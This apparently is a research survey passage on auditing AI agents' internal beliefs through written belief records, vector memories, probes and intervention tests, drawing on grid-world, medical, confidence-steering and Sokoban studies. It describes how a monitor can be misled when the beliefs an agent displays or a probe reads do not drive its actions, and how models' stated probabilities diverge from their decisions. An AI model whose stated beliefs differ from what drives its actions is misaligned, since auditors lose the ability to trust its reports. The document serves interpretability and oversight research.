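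After each action, the agent drafts an update to its written beliefs. A separate call to the same language model checks the draft for contradictions, such as a microwave that is both open and closed, and for conflicts with what the agent has observed. The agent revises the draft before acting on it. Another part of the system detects when the agent has stopped making progress and steers it towards the unresolved question.

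The tests covered household tasks in a text game called ALFWorld, office work with software tools, the diagnosis of software failures, and medical diagnosis. With each of three recent language models, the method scored higher than every alternative in all four. The results for Qwen3.7-Plus were:

| Agent | Household | Office | Software failures | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 62.7% | 43.6% | 24.3% | 38.9% |
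| Progression of States | 88.8% | 56.4% | 38.8% | 45.0% |
| Same, without consistency checks | 73.9% | 44.6% | 31.1% | 44.5% |

The checks made a large difference in the household and office tasks, where conditions change as the agent acts, but almost none in medical diagnosis. Luo and colleagues found that in many of the wrong diagnoses, the agent had received correct information but lacked the knowledge to interpret it. A record of such a case can be consistent and well supported and still lead to the wrong conclusion, as with the fund's dead alarm.

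The links to evidence help an auditor most. If R1 had needed to cite an observation for its Mastermind deduction, an auditor could have searched the log and found that no such guess existed. The list of open questions is also useful. In one software failure, the agent noted that it did not yet know whether requests were slow because of the database or processing inside the service. This made it easy to see why it then checked processor activity, which supported the second explanation.

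The record is long, however, and maintaining it takes many tokens. On the software failures, the method used about 1.8 million tokens per case, five times as many as the full-history agent. The checker is also the same model as the agent, so it may share the agent's mistaken assumptions. The agent sets each confidence separately, so the confidences don't form a posterior, and two explanations that can't both be true could have confidences of 80% and 70%.

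A designer who has a model of the task can compute the agent's beliefs as probabilities and give them to the language model. *Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026) runs an exact Bayesian filter outside the language model and passes it only the posterior, not the history. On the tiger problem and a simulated network attack, this agent earned more reward and was better calibrated than one that described its beliefs in words. But the filter needs the task's transition and observation probabilities, which nobody has for most tasks where people use language models.

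### Replacing the sentences with vectors

Luo and colleagues themselves suggest that future agents should store the state of the world in a compact vector, because rewriting text uses tokens and can distort or lose information. Ding, Li and colleagues build such an agent in *LAMB* (also October 2026). Its memory has one vector for evidence that all hypotheses share and eight vectors for competing hypotheses, each with a weight. After every action, the agent compares the outcome with what each hypothesis predicted and updates the vectors. The language model receives them as twelve extra inputs alongside the current observation.

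During training, the memory also has to predict true facts from the simulator:

$$p(y_1,\dots,y_Q) = \sum_{i=1}^{8} w_i \prod_{q=1}^{Q} p(y_q \mid c, \delta_i),$$

where $y_1,\dots,y_Q$ are the facts, $c$ is the shared vector, $\delta_i$ is a hypothesis and $w_i$ its weight. Because each hypothesis makes its own full set of predictions, the memory can represent how facts depend on each other. Suppose a mug is equally likely to be in the cabinet or the sink. One hypothesis can place it in the cabinet and another in the sink, so the memory gives no probability to the mug being in both places or in neither. Two separate claims that each put the mug's chance at 50% lose this connection. If a reader treats them as independent, each impossible case gets 25%. A sentence such as "the mug is in the cabinet or the sink" would avoid the problem, but a list of separately labelled claims may not include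 one.

On ALFWorld, Ding and colleagues' vector-based agent completed 92.5% of tasks within 30 actions. PABU, a similar agent that keeps its memory as text, completed 86.5%. On longer science experiments, the figures were 83.5% and 61.5%. PABU used a fifth of its ALFWorld actions to retry things that had already failed, which the vector-based agent never did.

A recall test suggests why. Both agents processed the same observations, and eight steps later a reader had to pick out an earlier observation from four candidates. The reader always succeeded with either the vectors or the full history, but only 33% of the time with PABU's text, where guessing would give 25%. The test used just 24 cases and one text-based design, so other written beliefs may retain more. Still, the result shows that a readable summary can omit much of what the agent observed, including facts an auditor might later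 need.

The vectors keep more information but seem at first to fail the meaning check. Ding and colleagues say their design does not give the parts a uniquely identifiable meaning, and one of their experiments supports this. An agent trained without the shared vector still completed 93.5% of tasks within 50 actions, compared with 95.5% for the full design. The hypothesis vectors can apparently hold most of the evidence meant for the shared vector, so an auditor can't rely on the vectors' names to tell what they contain.

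An auditor could use the part of the network that predicts simulator facts as a probe, which an ordinary recurrent policy lacks. This probe covers only the kinds of facts that the simulator supplied in training, and the published tests measure recall and task success rather than whether the weights are correct probabilities. Ding and colleagues describe the shared vector in one household task as recording that a lamp is on a dresser and that two drawers are empty. The policy receives only the vector, not this description, so an auditor would have to establish that the description is right before relying on it.

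## If the belief is changed, does the action change with it?

Even if an auditor establishes that a vector means "the lamp is on the dresser", the agent may not use that vector to choose its actions. Suppose the fund runs two copies of its filter on the same alarms. One sends its belief to the auditor's screen, and the other sends its belief to the trading program. The number on the screen is accurate, and it predicts every trade because the two copies always agree. But if somebody changed that number from 10% to 90%, the fund would still hold the asset, because the trading program uses the other copy's belief.

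If the beliefs a trading agent displays on a screen don't affect its trades, an auditor could watch both for years without discovering this. A probe can mislead in the same way, by accurately reading a belief from the hidden state that the agent doesn't use when it acts. The auditor therefore has to change the belief and see whether the action changes too.

### How the test works

An intervention test has five steps:

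1. Record the agent's memory and choose a different belief for it.
2. Before making any edit, work out which action the new belief should lead to.
3. Edit the belief, leaving the observation and the rest of the memory as they were.
4. Run the policy and compare its action with the prediction.
5. Repeat with random edits of the same size, to measure how often any disturbance changes the action.

Under the fund's written rule, raising the belief in stress from 10% to 35% should switch the action from holding to hedging, while raising it from 35% to 65% should not change the action. The second edit is worth making too, because a policy that changes its action after both edits is not following the rule.

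With an exact filter, the edit replaces one number. In a recurrent network, many activations may encode the belief together, so researchers often use a probe to choose the edit. If a linear probe gives the memory $h$ a score of $p \cdot h$, the smallest change that raises the score to $\alpha$ is

$$h' = h + \frac{\alpha - p\cdot h}{\lVert p\rVert^2}\,p.$$

A probe that computes $2h_1 + h_2$ gives the memory (1, 0) a score of 2. Adding (2, 1) to the memory changes it to (3, 1) and raises the score to 7.

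Editing a belief found by a probe can leave the action unchanged even if the policy uses that belief. The network might store the belief twice, with the probe reading one copy and the policy using the other. An edit can also change the action without acting through the belief, if the added vector directly alters the units that produce the action.

### A language model in a grid world

*The belief-action gap in language model agents*, from October 2026, compares beliefs with actions in gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI. The model has to collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal on a 9×9 grid. At each step it receives a text map of the whole grid and whether it has the key, but no record of earlier steps. It then reasons in writing and chooses one of four moves. The researchers collected 200 trajectories with 3,194 decisions.

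The researchers estimated the model's beliefs in two ways. They used probes on its activations to get probabilities for where it was, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. In separate runs, they asked the model direct questions, such as whether the square to its left was a wall.

To judge whether an action fits a belief, they also needed to know which outcomes the model favoured. They inferred this from its choices, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. It assigns each state $s$ a value $g(s)$ so that the model's moves tend to lead to states with higher values. If $q(s)$ is the estimated belief and $T(s,a)$ the state that follows action $a$, the *belief-action gap* is

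$$\max_{a'} \sum_s q(s)\, g(T(s,a')) \;-\; \sum_s q(s)\, g(T(s,a)).$$

The gap is the expected value lost by taking action $a$ instead of the best action under the estimated belief. For example, if the fund held the asset when its estimated belief in stress was 35.3%, its expected payoff would be −0.77, while hedging would pay 0, so the gap would be 0.77.

The researchers measured the gap both after the model had reasoned and when they forced it to move without reasoning. The last two rows of the table cover only states that were not in the training data for the probes or the value model.

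| | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Entropy (spread) of the decoded belief | 1.494 | 2.085 |
| Exact position decoded correctly | 34.8% | 13.1% |
| Moves predicted by the inferred values | 29.2% | 45.2% |

After reasoning, the moves fitted the decoded beliefs better, although those beliefs had become less certain. Errors in decoding the state don't explain the gap between moves and beliefs, because it was about as large in the decisions where every probe was right (0.514 before reasoning and 0.288 after). Errors in the inferred values might explain part of it, because they can make a move look inconsistent with the belief. Before reasoning, those values predicted 29.2% of moves, while random guessing among four moves would get 25%.

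The less certain beliefs don't show that the model lost track of its position either. The map stayed in its context, so the model could look up its position at any time and didn't have to store it where the probes read. This is the study's main limitation as a test of whether beliefs control actions. The fund's policy receives only the belief, whereas the belief decoded here is an estimate that the model's policy never had to use. The grid was also fully visible, so the correct belief was certain from the start.

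### Changes of mind without changes of belief

The researchers also interrupted the model's reasoning at up to 80 points per decision and forced it to choose a move. The preferred move changed six times on average before settling, typically about halfway through the reasoning.

For 46 of these decisions, the researchers compared the changes with the model's answers to six questions about its current state (four about neighbouring walls, one about the key and one about the door). The preferred move changed 682 times. At least one of the six answers switched between right and wrong in only 14 of those cases (2.1%). The preferred move went from optimal to suboptimal 161 times, and all six answers were correct throughout in 66 of these cases.

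This is weaker evidence than it sounds that beliefs have little to do with actions, because the questions cover only part of what the model has to work out. The grid doesn't change while the model reasons, and most of the difficulty is in finding a route. A model that detects a dead end eight squares away should change its move without changing any of the six answers.

Three other cases are harder to explain this way. In each, the model moved into a wall, although when asked, it correctly answered that the direction was blocked. The questions came in a separate run, so the model may have computed the answer only when asked.

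### Editing the reasoning

For their first interventions, the researchers edited the model's written reasoning. They stopped it partway and added a sentence asserting that, on a second look at the grid, the correct move was the model's second choice. In the 201 cases where this differed from the move the model eventually made, the effect depended on how strongly the model already favoured that eventual move:

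| Probability of the eventual move before the edit | Switched to the inserted move |
|---|---|
| Below 70% | 100% |
| 70% to 85% | 92.5% |
| 85% to 95% | 90.0% |
| 95% or more | 62.5% |

A neutral sentence that named no move changed the preferred move only 9.6% of the time, so the content of the sentence mattered. But because the other sentence named a move, the result shows that the model often follows a written conclusion, even a wrong one, and not whether it would act on a changed belief. A sentence such as "the square to the right is a wall" would test that, since the model would have to work out for itself what the wall means for its move.

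This test is well suited to agents with written beliefs. In the design by Lidayan and colleagues, the written belief is the policy's only record of the past. An auditor could change one fact in the agent's belief about a Wordle game, such as the position of the letter A, and check whether the next guess is consistent with the change. The edit doesn't require a probe, and anyone can read exactly what changed.

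### Editing the activations

Edits to gpt-oss-20b's activations had much less effect. The researchers could predict fairly well how decided the model was from its activations for the last 12 or so words and word fragments of the reasoning. When they added a vector associated with a particular move to these activations, the model switched to that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as with a random vector of the same size.

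Replacing a small part of these activations with the corresponding part from another decision never produced that decision's move, but replacing all of them did in 20.8% of cases.

The researchers caution that these failures don't show that the model doesn't use the information. They tried only certain layers and directions, and they had no edit known to work in this model, so they couldn't tell whether the method was at fault. The readout that led them to these activations measured how settled the model's choice was rather than which move it favored. After each edit, the model could still use the map and its earlier reasoning. The steering vector, like the inserted sentence, targeted a move, so neither experiment edited a belief about the state of the world.

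Editing another model's confidence, which is closer to a belief, had a large effect on its behavior. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave Gemma 3 27B factual questions with four possible answers and the option to abstain. They averaged its activations over 25 questions it had answered correctly with high confidence, did the same for 25 it had answered correctly with low confidence, and used the difference between the averages as a steering vector. On 500 new questions, the model abstained 66.5% of the time under the strongest steering towards low confidence and 7.0% under the strongest steering towards high confidence.

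This could happen because the edit changed the model's confidence (the belief, in the fund example) or how much confidence the model required before answering (the 20% threshold). A statistical analysis attributed 67.1% of the effect to shifted confidence and 26.2% to a changed decision rule, so the edit did not change confidence alone.

The 67.1% is also less informative than it seems. Kumaran and colleagues measured the shift in confidence as the change in the probability of the best answer minus the change in the probability of abstaining. Since the model chooses its most probable option, this is nearly a measure of the choice itself. It would have shifted in much the same way if the vector had acted directly on the decision to abstain.

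The intervention test also requires predicting what each edit should do. For language models, *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) treats both text in the context and a steering vector as changes to the model's belief in a concept. Its Bayesian formula accurately predicts behaviour as the context gets longer or the vector stronger. Its results also show that behaviour can change suddenly once the combined effect of the two passes a threshold. A small edit with no effect is therefore weak evidence that a belief is unused. The fund, for example, would still hold the asset if its belief were raised from 5% to 15%.

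### What an auditor can test without editing

Outsiders can't access the activations of many commercial models. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) propose two tests that need only the model's answers. They give the model a patient's case and ask for the probability of a disease, then give it the same case in a separate run and ask for a decision.

The first test is whether the stated probability includes all the information about the disease that affects the model's decision. If the model gives each of a hundred patients a 30% probability of disease but treats only half of them, and the treated half turn out to be ill more often, its decisions contain information that the stated probabilities leave out. The second test is whether the model's choices shift consistently towards the actions that suit the disease as the stated probability rises. Neither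 test requires knowing how the model weighs a missed diagnosis against a false alarm.

Yamin and colleagues found that decisions in four medical settings contained information missing from the stated probabilities, though the discrepancy was small for the strongest models. Smolin and Wilder (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, using 16 different prompts per case, each eliciting a probability, a decision or a bet. The cases concerned screening for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf and the results of social science experiments.

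The researchers used a model's answers to some of the prompts to infer a single number for each case, which they interpreted as the model's belief and used to predict its other answers. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of answers correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These models also came closer to switching decisions at a fixed threshold, as the fund does at 20%. Weaker models were much less predictable, so the inconsistencies in gpt-oss-20b may be partly due to its limited ability.

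Failing these tests would show that a model's stated probability is not the belief behind its decisions. Passing them does not prove that it is, because the fund with two copies of its filter would pass perfectly even though the number on the screen has no effect on its trades.

### Steering a Sokoban player

Researchers have had more success editing recurrent agents, most clearly in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes back, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent with three recurrent layers that learned to play from reward, without an explicit model of the game. Its memory has the same layout as the board, with 32 activations per layer for each square.

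Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to predict, for every square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, if it did either. The probes did far better than similar ones that received only the board. The predictions for all the squares formed connected routes, which the researchers interpret as the agent's plan.

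To test whether the agent followed this plan, they built levels with a short route and a long one. Without any edit, the agent took the short route. They then added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares on the short route, and its vector for the appropriate direction to the start of the long one. They counted the edit as a success if the agent solved the level by the long route.

| Edited layer | Agent's own route: probe vectors | Agent's own route: random vectors | Box's route: probe vectors | Box's route: random vectors |
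|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random vectors sometimes sent the agent the long way round too, so the comparison with them is necessary. The 200 levels of each type were rotations and reflections of only 25 designs. Even so, the differences are large, and after an edit the probes often decoded a new plan that followed the long route across the rest of the board.

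A further experiment makes disruption an unlikely explanation for the results. In another 200 levels, the agent always blocked a corridor with its first push and failed. When Bush and colleagues edited the plan to include entering the corridor or pushing the box out of the way, the agent could solve levels that it otherwise failed. In all these experiments, weak edits left the plan unchanged, and very strong ones pushed the activations outside their normal range.

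### The same information, edited in different ways

Success rates also depend heavily on where and how researchers make the edit. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) tested the same type of agent on difficult standard levels. Their probe for box directions had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of 86.4 out of 100, and edits based on it changed the agent's action as intended in 49.3% of cases. Their probe for the agent's own direction scored 72.3, but edits based on it worked in only 7.1% of cases.

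That 7.1% is far below the 90% or more in the table, although both figures concern the agent's own movements. Bush and colleagues edited a whole route in simple levels at every step, whereas Taufeeque and colleagues edited one square and looked at the next action. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that the old plan remained in the rest of the memory and conflicted with the edit. When they stopped editing, the agent usually went back to a better plan.

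In a follow-up, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected the network's activations directly and found that particular ones represented movement in particular directions. They counted an edit as successful if it could produce any suitable alternative action. Edits to the agent-movement activations succeeded in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% for edits based on the earlier probe. An auditor who relied on the probe's failed edits would have greatly underestimated how much this information mattered.

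Editing the activations for the movements of both the boxes and the agent succeeded in 88.1% of cases. Editing a group of activations that collects the next action just before the output succeeded in 99.7%, but that is close to choosing the action directly. Erasing the stored plan gives better evidence that the agent depends on it. When the researchers repeatedly wiped the memory of the 59 groups of activations that held routes, the agent's success rate fell by 57.6%. Wiping the 37 other groups lowered it by 10.5%.

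### Plans and maps

These hidden states held a plan, which a belief would not show. The whole Sokoban board is visible, so the correct belief assigns a probability of 100% to the current position, and an auditor who read it would learn nothing beyond what is on the board. Taufeeque and colleagues' box probe used the hidden state to predict at least 90% of box movements 50 steps in advance, which could give an auditor time to stop the agent before an irreversible push. With a belief-state policy, the auditor would have to run the policy forward to work out the plan.

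Nothing is hidden in Sokoban, so these experiments don't show that an auditor can edit a recurrent agent's belief about something it can't see. *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (2023) provides closer evidence. Its recurrent agents had no vision but reached their goals in new buildings 95.1% of the time, and the researchers could decode detailed maps of free space from the agents' memories. When they transplanted one agent's memory into a second blind agent, the second navigated the same route far better than it could without the transplant. It also took shortcuts, skipping detours the first had made while feeling its way around obstacles.

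The second agent was therefore using what the first had learned about the building, not just repeating its moves. But the transplant replaced the entire memory, so it doesn't show which part mattered. A narrower test would change one wall in the decoded map and check whether the agent walks around it. The tiger problem would allow a more precise test of a recurrent agent, because we know the beliefs at which the correct action changes.
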